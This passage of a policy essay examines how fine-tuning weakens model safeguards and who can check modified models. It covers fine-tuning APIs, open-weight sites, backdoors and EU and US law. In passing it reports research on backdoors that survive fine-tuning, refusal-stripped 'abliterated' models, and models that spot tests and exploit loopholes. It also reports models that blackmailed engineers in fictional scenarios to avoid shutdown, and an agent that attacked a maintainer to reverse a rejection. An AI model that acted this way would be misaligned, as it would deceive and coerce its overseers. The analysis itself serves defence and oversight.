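OpenAI and Microsoft both test the finished model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 test categories, including hate, advice on illegal acts, self-harm instructions and sexual content involving minors. If the failed answers in any category exceed its threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and blocks it if it produces too much harmful content in the same four categories as the data scan. Customers can't change the thresholds.

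Microsoft's description of its tests names three old models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. In April, Microsoft was still expanding its fine-tuning service with cheaper training for the reasoning model o4-mini (Microsoft, 2026), and it isn't clear whether the same tests apply to that model.

Whether a model passes a safety test also depends partly on chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave fine-tuned models 440 unsafe instructions and found that an unchanged model's score varied from one test to the next. Scores also varied with the random seed used in training, as they did for Cao and colleagues. In the most extreme case, one version of a small Llama model complied with 73 per cent of the instructions and another with 82 per cent. A service with a threshold between those figures would block one and release the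 other.

Customers notice such inconsistencies. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset produced a model that passed OpenAI's test, but the same data and settings later produced one that failed. A reply says OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed on OpenAI's fine-tuning API that people can defeat checks of this kind.

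If the service still runs the model, it can monitor it for problems that earlier checks missed. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A company can likewise withdraw a customer's tuned model.

A service that gives customers the fine-tuned model file, as Tinker and Together AI do, has to run any tests before handing it over, because it can't monitor the model afterwards.

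### Staged release

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can first host the model on its own servers and see how people use it. Casper and colleagues call this staged deployment. The developer might begin with a small group of testers, then admit more people, and publish the weights only after fixing the problems it has found.

A developer can offer fine-tuning as one stage before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues think the developer would usually not want to restrict the training data at this stage, because it wants to see what people will attempt once they have the weights. With no filter to evade, malicious customers would have little reason to disguise their data. That seems right about people who use the fine-tuning service, but a patient attacker could wait for the weights to be released.

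Thinking Machines has taken both approaches. It launched its Inkling model in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the model was available for fine-tuning on Tinker and that the full weights were already on Hugging Face. The company could therefore learn from Tinker's customers, but not in time to change the release. It only previewed the smaller Inkling-Small and planned to publish its weights after testing.

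Developers can also use technical methods to give people part of a model. One way is to put some layers on the user's machine and keep the rest on the developer's server, so that neither part works alone. This is slow because the two machines have to exchange data for every token, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how hard that would be for a large model. Another option is to release an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth of what a useful language model needs.

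Staging may be rare. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for the most-downloaded 2025 model from each of ten leading open-weight developers and found no mention of staging. Some of the developers may have done it without reporting it.

### Download sites and the number of modified models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, Hugging Face and similar sites become the best places to look for modified versions. A site's operators can see the files, the account that uploaded them and how often people download them. They can delete a model or make people request access to it. They can't see what people do with a model after downloading it, or any modified version that its maker keeps private.

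Nobody has a reliable total for modified models. The figure of over 900,000 for Hugging Face includes originals, and the more careful counts, by Han and Takahashi and by 10a Labs, cover only part of the site and exclude models inside fine-tuning services or on private machines. If makers kept publishing models without refusals at the latest rate that 10a Labs measured, its count would have passed 6,000 by the end of November. "Thousands" therefore remains a safe lower bound for the number of modifiers but is certainly too low for the number of modified models.

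Casper and colleagues say that sites like Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Users may upload thousands of new models a day, and the models differ in design, so a single testing program won't work on all of them. Outside researchers could do some of the testing, but some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles to discourage even good-faith testing.

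Computing costs shouldn't be the obstacle, at least for a simple refusal test. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If an 8-billion-parameter model gives 500-token answers to the 288 harmful requests that Cao and colleagues used, the test takes about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP, or six seconds on an H100 at the efficiency assumed earlier. Chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training models, but even at a hundredth of that speed the test would take ten minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A site could afford to test its popular models this way and publish the scores.

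Deciding what to do with a model that fails is harder, because some people need models without refusals for legitimate work. A label showing the score would warn the hospital-software firm without taking the model away from security researchers. It would also help malicious users find the model, though many makers already advertise that they have removed the refusals.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

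People may mislabel the models they modify, so researchers have developed ways to work out where a model came from. Pre-training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a modified model stays close to its original. If the modifier used LoRA and merged the add-on, subtracting the original matrix from the modified one leaves BA, a recognisable low-rank matrix.

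Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone, and statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Testing one pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole site takes a lot, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. The 2,700 derivatives that Han and Takahashi found would make about 3.6 million pairs.

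A regulator rarely needs the whole family tree of models. If it is worried about one dangerous original, it only has to compare each new upload with that model, which should be manageable even with thousands of uploads a day.

Bigger gaps appear when a modifier has done more than fine-tune one parent. Many people now merge several models by averaging their weights, but current methods mostly assume a single parent. Distillation passes on abilities but not weights. For example, Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. A comparison of weights would probably not connect Inkling with Kimi. Someone could also disguise a model's origin, and Casper and colleagues say researchers still need methods that can withstand this.

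A developer can make its models easier to trace by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights or in the model's behaviour. But common changes such as fine-tuning, compression and merging can make current watermarks on a model's output undetectable. Casper and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that a developer trained a model in a particular way, for example without a certain kind of data. These would be very useful for checking a filtered model, but producing them for a large training run takes far too much computing.

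### Cloud providers and export controls

A cloud provider that rents out chips knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long, but it doesn't normally see what they are training. The three chip-hours of the worked example look like any other small job. Fine-tuning on 150 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of the original pre-training data, would take about 44,000 chip-hours and cost around $120,000. A provider would notice a customer that size, but would still have to ask what the chips were for. Reaching the European Commission's one-third criterion would take about 1.5 million chip-hours. Cloud records could therefore help a regulator find the largest modifiers, but would be almost useless for finding the cheap jobs that remove refusals.

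Governments have also looked to export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Khawam argues that these controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. To apply them to modified models, governments would need to know which chokepoints matter for those models.

Chips are a poor point of control for fine-tuning. Restricting their supply may delay a Chinese company's next large model, but anyone who can get one H100 for an afternoon can fine-tune an existing model. Published weights are also a poor point of control, because people abroad already have them. A January 2025 US rule on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration later dropped, excluded open-weight models, as King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains. According to Just Security,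 an American journal of law and national security, controls on open models would force developers to check who was downloading them, defeating the purpose of open access, and would do little about misuse at home. Another Just Security article, from August 2026, says export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed once open weights and fine-tuning communities have spread the technology.

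The remaining candidates for checking a modified model are the companies whose services people use. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that the debate has paid too much attention to chips and too little to cloud services, APIs, identity systems and monitoring tools. Focusing on services fits the evidence on fine-tuning better than focusing on chips, because service companies have a continuing relationship with each customer and can end it.

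The legal basis is less secure. The government's view is that letting a foreigner use a hosted model is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that existing export rules do not favour this view, because "theoretical or potential access" to a model does not count as releasing it. Lawfare mentions another idea in the American debate, which is to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That could remove many modified models from American servers, including harmless ones, but people could still download them from servers elsewhere.

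### Deployers and people at home

A deployer may be able to see what matters most to its users even if it doesn't know which earlier models its model was built from. The hospital-software firm, for example, can notice that its letters leave out drug doses without knowing that history. A deployer can also test the finished product, read a sample of conversations where privacy law allows, add a filter, or stop selling the product.

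A company that deploys a modified model needs to know to check it. Fraser and colleagues think that most well-intentioned developers who deploy a fine-tuned model are probably unaware that it has become less safe. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well as relying on its 13 categories. However, it scheduled its evaluation platform to close on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another tool, Promptfoo. Large companies will cope with the change, but small ones may stop testing.

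Nobody monitors a person who runs a model at home. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but the person can switch it off. Others may be able to notice only if that person uploads the model, buys something suspicious or contacts a victim.

### Duties that each party could carry out

The strongest argument for involving fine-tuning services and download sites is that there are few of them. Regulators can't supervise thousands of modifiers, but they could supervise Together AI and Tinker, and require each to run a standard refusal test before handing over a tuned model. Someone determined to avoid the test could rent a chip for $8. The test would mainly help careless and inexperienced modifiers, who are also the most likely to fix a problem once they hear about it. For the few modifiers that use enormous compute, cloud providers could report the size of the job, and the regulator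 could ask the modifier for other details.

Overseers can ask the original developer for more than a test before release. A regulator could require a period of hosted fine-tuning for the most capable models, followed by a report on what customers tried and what the developer changed as a result. The developer could also keep a reference copy of the weights so that others could trace modified versions later, but it would have to do this before publishing, while it can still change its plans.

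Oversight of deployment depends least on knowing who modified a model, because a regulator can buy the product and test it. Tracing which model a product was built on would still help after something went wrong. If a fault came from a particular open-weight model, the regulator could ask deployers for their weights, find the other products built on that model and warn their users.

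## What a check at one stage misses at the others

Several organisations may check a model before the public uses it. All of them can do their work properly and still let a fault through, because each examines something different.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic wants a chatbot that answers patients' messages and books appointments. Its contractor chooses an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that did well in its developer's safety tests, but downloads a medical version that a stranger has published on Hugging Face. The contractor pays a fine-tuning service a few dollars to train this version on 5,000 past exchanges between patients and receptionists, then connects the result to the clinic's calendar and patient records. By the chatbot's launch, the developer has tested the original model, the service has screened the exchanges, and the contractor has confirmed that the chatbot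 books appointments correctly.

### The developer's test before release

The developer tested the original weights, measuring how often the model refused harmful requests and, if the developer was thorough, what the model could do with the refusals removed. The refusal results are useful to the clinic only if later training doesn't change the model's refusal behavior.

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. They found that fine-tuning changed safety unpredictably, so tests of the original model were a poor guide to the safety of its fine-tuned versions.

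*SafeTune* describes a case very close to the clinic's, in which Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on a medical exam barely changed, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent, but its refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 87 to 57.5 per cent. The model began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. The result appears to come from a single training run, so the refusal rate might have fallen more or less in another run.

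The clinic's appointment messages may be no safer as training data. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes training several open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking service. The models gave strong refusals to 42.6 per cent of harmful requests on average before fine-tuning, and to a single-digit percentage afterwards. The damage was worst when the messages still contained personal information, which gives the contractor a second reason to remove patients' names before training. But refusals also fell when that information had been removed, so removing names doesn't solve the problem.

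The developer's report can therefore be accurate about the original model but a poor guide to what the chatbot will refuse. It is a better guide to what the chatbot could do if its refusals failed, since a few thousand booking messages are unlikely to teach it dangerous biology. But tests for dangerous abilities have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer may miss dangerous abilities even in the model it tested.

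### A backdoor from an earlier stage

The contractor knows nothing about the person who made the medical version. That person might have added a backdoor or used a public dataset containing poisoned data, meaning examples that somebody planted to cause a particular fault. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through many hands, sometimes in several countries. This makes it easier for one person to add a backdoor and harder to work out who was responsible.

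The contractor's own fine-tuning may not erase everything the stranger left behind. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it reveal its hidden instructions, then fine-tuned it on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The backdoor became less reliable but still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that had never had a backdoor, so anyone who tested only the sorting would have thought the two were equally good.

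*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) calls this survival "backdoor persistence". It adds that fine-tuning on several tasks in turn can make a backdoor more persistent, especially with methods meant to stop a model from forgetting earlier training. A careful developer might choose such a method to keep the original model's good behaviour.

Both papers describe attacks that researchers built to show what is possible. They don't show how many published models have backdoors, and nobody seems to know. But there is clearly an opportunity to distribute such models. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a term for models modified to remove refusals. The total presumably includes many repackaged copies. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have been downloaded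 millions of times.

Harabor and colleagues also tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adjusting their internal activity as they ran. An adjustment based on a few general questions worked no better than a random one. Basing it on the trigger worked better, but the clinic wouldn't know the trigger. The one-example repair that Zhang and colleagues tested did disable a backdoor without using the trigger, but the clinic could not easily confirm that such a repair had worked, because it wouldn't know what to type to set off the backdoor.

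As a simpler precaution, the contractor could download the original weights from the developer and do the medical training itself. It would still have to trust the developer, but it would no longer depend on a stranger.

### Screening the training data

The fine-tuning service scans the 5,000 exchanges for harmful content. The scan would catch a batch of abusive messages added by mistake, but it doesn't fully protect the clinic, because a dataset can make a model less safe without containing anything recognisably harmful. Fine-tuning on harmless instructions has already been shown to weaken refusals.

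Deliberately harmful data can also get through screening. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data written by an AI model could pass screening and still make another model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean data, so checking a dataset in isolation can miss the danger.

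Ordinary mistakes are a more likely problem for the clinic. Suppose a receptionist spent two years giving patients outdated advice about fasting before a blood test. The scan would pass these messages because they contain nothing violent or hateful, and the chatbot would learn to repeat the advice. A nurse who read a sample of the messages would have a better chance of noticing the error.

### Testing only the clinic's own task

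The contractor holds back 500 exchanges from training and uses them to test whether the finished chatbot offers the right appointment and gives the right directions to the building. The clinic cares most about this test, and it might well reveal the bad fasting advice if a nurse marked the answers. It would probably not reveal that the chatbot has stopped refusing to help with crimes, because few patients in the old messages will have asked for such help.

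*SafeTune* also describes a general safety test that gave false reassurance. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only slightly, from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. On questions designed to draw out unfair lending, the refusal rate fell from 8.3 per cent to zero, and the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. The model already did badly on these questions before fine-tuning, and someone using only the general test would have missed both the original problem and the deterioration.

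The clinic therefore needs to test with risky questions from its own field as well as general ones. *SafeTune* asked its clinical model how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without the withdrawal appearing in the log. The model kept repeating a stock sentence about regulations, neither answering nor refusing, and a hurried tester might have marked that response as safe.

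Patients may also write in languages that the contractor didn't test. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) reports on a model that researchers trained on only 400 examples to summarise news articles in one sentence. Its summaries improved, but its measured rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 percentage points (plausible range 1.9 to 7.2). In another experiment, fine-tuning on instructions raised the Korean rate by 14.1 points, while random changes of the same size to the weights had no detectable effect. The harm apparently came from what the model learned, and even a small change to the weights could cause it.

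*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training, and it argues that safety evaluation should be a mandatory part of developing medical models for this use. That seems right, but a legal requirement to run "a safety test" would leave a lot undecided.

### How far safety scores move

Suppose the contractor does run a refusal test after fine-tuning, and the chatbot refuses 80 per cent of the harmful requests. Unlike the model's size of 8 billion parameters, this refusal rate is not a fixed property, though the clinic might reasonably take it for one. The experiments by Fraser and colleagues show in more detail why it isn't fixed.

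The researchers fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 questions and answers from Dolly and, separately, on the same number from Alpaca. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which brought the total to 150 fine-tuned versions. Their test used 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 kinds of risk, and another model judged whether each answer complied.

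| What changed | What happened to the share of unsafe instructions the model followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but the researchers repeated the test five times | It varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals |
| The random seed in training | It differed by up to 9 percentage points |
| The temperature, from 0 to 0.7 | It rose on average for Llama, with no clear effect for Mistral |
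| The training answers, from the dataset's to Llama's own | It was much lower |

The nine-point gap amounts to about 40 of the 440 instructions. It was between versions of Llama fine-tuned for four passes through Dolly with identical settings except for the seed. Randomness in the answers may also have contributed to the gap. In one case, the same model scolded a user who asked for insults aimed at Asian students, then wrote them when it received the request again.

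The main finding holds despite this instability, because training on Dolly or Alpaca made both open models substantially less safe in every comparison, whatever the seed. But someone comparing two versions of the clinic's chatbot, or deciding whether a repair had worked, could easily mistake a chance difference for an improvement.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, followed fewer unsafe instructions after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, probably because OpenAI added safeguards during or after the training. Such safeguards are good for customers, but they make it impossible to isolate the effect of the fine-tuning itself. Partway through the study, OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of the test questions, and the researchers finished with ten fewer questions. A clinic that tested its model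 in good faith through a company's service could be flagged too.

Three of the same researchers worked on a larger follow-up, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned four models on five datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions from several benchmarks. After training on school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Results also depended on the judge. As Llama-3.2-1B was trained for more passes through Alpaca, one automatic judge generally rated fewer answers as harmful while another rated more as compliant. Both could be right, since a model can give a harmless answer to a dangerous question instead of refusing it.

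Sometimes the judge is wrong. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, and its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27 to almost 49 per cent. When they read the output of one such model, they found it mostly answered the safety questions with single letters, many of which the judge had marked as unsafe. The model had become useless for conversation, which is a different fault from giving harmful answers.

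The choice of benchmark can affect a model's measured refusal rate more than the seed does. In *SafeTune*'s experiments, one medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 per cent of requests on one benchmark and 22.1 per cent on another. If a regulator required clinics to use only models with a refusal rate of at least 75 per cent, this model would pass on the first benchmark and fail on the second. The rule would have to specify the questions, the judge, the temperature and the number of repeats. Hacker and Holweg's comparison of the original and modified models would also need several runs of each.

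### The limit on what a clean result can prove

Even a perfect score leaves room for failures. Suppose the contractor asks 300 risky questions and gets 300 safe answers. If each answer independently has a probability p of being unsafe, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

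(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean answers, the contractor can rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. If 50 patients a day ask the chatbot risky questions about their medicines, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean an unsafe answer about every two days. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the contractor would need about 30,000 clean answers. With a single failure among the 300, the contractor could rule out only rates above about 1.6 per cent.

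Short tests are still worth running, because fine-tuning often does damage that is easy to detect. *SafeTune*'s clinical model failed to refuse 42.5 per cent of the harmful requests. If the contractor had spent an hour or less testing ten similar requests picked at random, the chance of ten refusals would have been about 0.4 per cent.

The formula also sets the limit on the failure rate too low for most real tests. It assumes that the questions are independent, but 300 rewordings of the same ten questions may provide little more evidence than the original ten. Fraser and colleagues' test has 440 questions but only ten about each kind of risk. If a model answered all ten questions about medical advice safely, for example, its failure rate on such questions could still be as high as 26 per cent. The formula also assumes that the judge detects every unsafe answer. If it detects only 80 per cent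 of them, the limit for 300 questions rises from 1 to 1.25 per cent.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to questions like those in the test. Suppose the stranger's backdoor has a trigger that appears in one patient message in 100,000. The chance that a test of 300 ordinary messages includes it is about 0.3 per cent. The chatbot could get a perfect score, and the contractor could calculate the 1 per cent limit correctly, but the chatbot would still misbehave whenever someone who knows the trigger types it.

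### Adding tools and patient records

So far, everyone has tested a model that only receives and returns text. The clinic's product can also look up records and change the calendar, so testing the model alone would miss any new failures these abilities create.

A test that only asks a model questions may miss harmful behavior that requires some way of acting on the world. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic (2026) cites a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of a software project rejected an autonomous AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on the volunteer to get the decision reversed.

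The clinic's small chatbot is more likely to reveal test results to the wrong patient than to blackmail anybody. The records system accepts any name the chatbot gives it, so the chatbot could show one patient another's results. It might also cancel the wrong appointment or obey an instruction hidden in an uploaded letter. The contractor could not have found the first fault by testing the model alone, because the model had no records to reveal.

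Some private information may already be in the weights. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that training on personal data also increases leakage. The clinic could therefore expose a patient's details through the model even if its records system, and any filter on it, worked perfectly.

Smaller changes can also affect safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research showing that a model's safety can change when a deployer gives it documents to consult. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds that safety can change when a model switches between answering directly and "thinking" first, without any change to its weights. The contractor might test the chatbot with thinking turned off, then turn it on a month later because patients complain about the booking mistakes.

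The clinic can test for many of these faults with little effort. It could add a few invented patients to a copy of its records, log in as one of them, and try to get the others' details. It could also upload a letter containing a hidden instruction and check whether the calendar changes. The tester needs the same tools, permissions and settings that real patients will encounter, but doesn't need to know anything about the weights.

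### Which checks find which faults

The table compares five checks on the clinic's chatbot, including the refusal test and the product test that the contractor might have skipped. The comparison assumes that competent people run the checks and that nobody knows the backdoor's trigger.

| Fault | Developer's test before release | Screening of the clinic's data | Test of the clinic's task | Refusal test after fine-tuning | Test of the finished product |
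|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge in the original model | Usually | No | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Backdoor in the stranger's medical version | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Openly harmful examples in the clinic's data | No | Usually | Rarely | If they weaken refusals | If testers send harmful requests |
| Refusals weakened by harmless data | No | No | Rarely | Usually | If testers send harmful requests |
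| Outdated advice learned from old messages | No | Rarely | If a nurse marks the answers | No | If testers ask about it |
| One patient's records shown to another | No | No | No | No | Usually |

Only a check after modification can show whether the clinic's own fine-tuning has weakened the chatbot's refusals. The developer can show beforehand that fine-tuning could weaken them, but it can't measure a loss that hasn't happened. A later check is also needed to find unsafe answers in a language that used to be safe, or a records fault that appears when the contractor connects a new tool. The clinic has to repeat the relevant tests each time the contractor retrains the model, changes its instructions or settings, or gives it access to something new, because earlier results describe a version it no longer uses.

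Repeating the tests won't reliably reveal the backdoor, because even a thousand more ordinary questions might not include the trigger. The clinic's best protection is therefore to find out where its weights came from before the contractor starts training.

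## Which modified models existing laws cover

The stranger who made the clinic's medical model and the contractor who trained it further both modified someone else's model. Neither would have a model developer's duties under the EU's guidance on general-purpose models, and probably not under California's law either, because both sets of rules go by the amount of computing used, and these modifications used almost none.

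Legislators can't use training compute to separate risky modifications from harmless ones. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, or about 25,000 tokens of training, removed most of its refusals. Training the same model on 10 million tokens of discharge letters would take 400 times as much compute, so no compute threshold can cover the first modification without also covering the second. A threshold can still separate large modifications from small ones, which is useful but a different aim.

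### The European one-third criterion

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when that has happened, the Commission uses

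compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the cost example, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 500,000 times the compute used in the $29 job. A modifier would reach it by training on 5 trillion tokens, or on 7.5 trillion with LoRA, which uses about a third less compute per token.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given dataset takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. A fixed threshold would have been stricter for people who modify large models.

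Modifiers who don't know how much compute the original developer used, and can't estimate it, use a third of one of the Act's general thresholds instead. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk, a category that normally starts at 10^25 FLOP, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The 70-billion-parameter model is below 10^25 FLOP, so if its developer kept the compute figure secret, the threshold for modifiers could fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A modifier would reach the lower threshold by training on about 80 billion tokens, which would cost about $63,000 at the lowest rental rate. Whether the same language-training job makes a company a provider could therefore depend on whether the original developer published its compute figure.

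The duties are light if the original model has no systemic risk. The modifier must document its changes and new data, publish a summary of that data and adopt a copyright policy for it. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Modifiers who release their model under a genuinely free and open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative.

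If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too. A modifier that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The modifier can argue that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities, but it can't escape the classification by pointing to the model's safeguards, which is sensible when safeguards are so cheap to remove.

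Very few modifiers will have any of these duties. The European Commission tells companies that a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, and its guidelines call the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The one-third figure is in the guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can change it without new legislation. In May 2026 it was still offering the July 2025 text of the guidelines. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems and added the nudification ban.

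The Commission seems unlikely to fine someone who removes a model's refusals for $29, because the Act ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, which removing refusals barely affects. A fine is still possible, since the criterion is only indicative and removing refusals arguably changes the risk a great deal. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

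Under the guidelines, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. Control of the weights may be an important factor. Customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service never receive the weights, so OpenAI might count as the modifier. The change would then be part of the lifecycle of OpenAI's own model, and OpenAI has to keep assessing that model's risks if it has systemic risk. It is less clear who counts as the modifier on Tinker, where the customer downloads the trained file.

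If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells the product there becomes the model's provider, even if it hasn't changed the weights. The hospital-software firm should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before it chooses a model.

### California's running total

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Covered companies must explain how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they deploy a model, and tell the state about serious incidents. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies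 to a preceding foundation model".

The EU compares the modifier's compute with the original developer's, whereas California adds up the compute from all training stages. Suppose a model took 9.9 × 10^25 operations to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24, or about 2 per cent. That company is far below the EU threshold, but in California the total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. A modifier of the 70-billion-parameter model would have to add about 15 times the original training compute to reach California's threshold.

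It is less clear whether the company that added the 2 per cent is a "frontier developer" and has any duties. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) says the statute seems to count the original model's compute toward the total of whoever fine-tunes it. He argues that this would be hard to apply because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen, so neither a company fine-tuning Qwen nor a regulator can calculate the total. He adds that Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and is large enough for the law's heavier duties, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a customer-service bot. But if the original compute doesn't count, he warns, companies such as Cursor and Harvey could fine-tune open-weight models, deploy near-frontier models and face little oversight.

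*More on SB 53*, an Out of Control newsletter article from before the bill passed, argues instead that a large company could avoid the law by licensing another company's model and customising it. The bill defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the amount of computing power that defines such a model. The article reasons that someone who fine-tunes another company's model hasn't used that much. A reader commented that the definition of a frontier model expressly includes the original training run.

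The newsletter's reading seems better to me in law, because it gives both definitions something to do.

The original compute helps decide whether the model is a frontier model, and a person's own compute decides whether that person is a frontier developer. Counting the original compute toward the person's total would have odd results. A hobbyist who spent $29 fine-tuning a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would become a frontier developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page also describes the definition as aimed at developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", a description that does not fit Airbnb. But Curl is right that if only a modifier's own compute counts, the modifier has no duties until it has used 10^26 operations itself. That much compute would cost about $190 million at the lowest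 rental rate.

SB 53 also left the original developer's duties unclear. *Out of Control* warned that a developer might have to update its published report whenever a stranger, even an anonymous one, substantially modified its model. It recommended adding one sentence to rule this out.

### New York and the bill California vetoed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its amended version copies California's definition almost word for word, so the dispute over fine-tuning applies to it too. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

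The amendment also removed a useful provision. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it applied to models distilled from a frontier model. Curl had warned about this gap in California's law. A developer could train a large model and distil it into a smaller one that is nearly as capable but below the threshold. The developer of the large model would still be covered as a company, but another company that did the distilling might not be.

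New York took a more practical approach to incident reporting. According to the governor's approval message, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), if an unaffiliated third party has modified the model, the developer's incident report may describe the limits of what the developer knows. Regulators still learn about the incident, and the developer doesn't have to claim knowledge it lacks about what third parties do.

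SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have divided responsibility more clearly. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have been responsible for the result, which would have counted as a new covered model. Below those thresholds, the original developer would have remained responsible, as thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* explains. Since 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $57 million even at the lowest rental rate, the original developer would have been responsible for nearly all fine-tuned versions. That is a heavy burden for a company that publishes weights and can't control what others do with them. But every fine-tuned version of a covered model would have had somebody responsible for it, which isn't true under SB 53.

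### China and the United Kingdom

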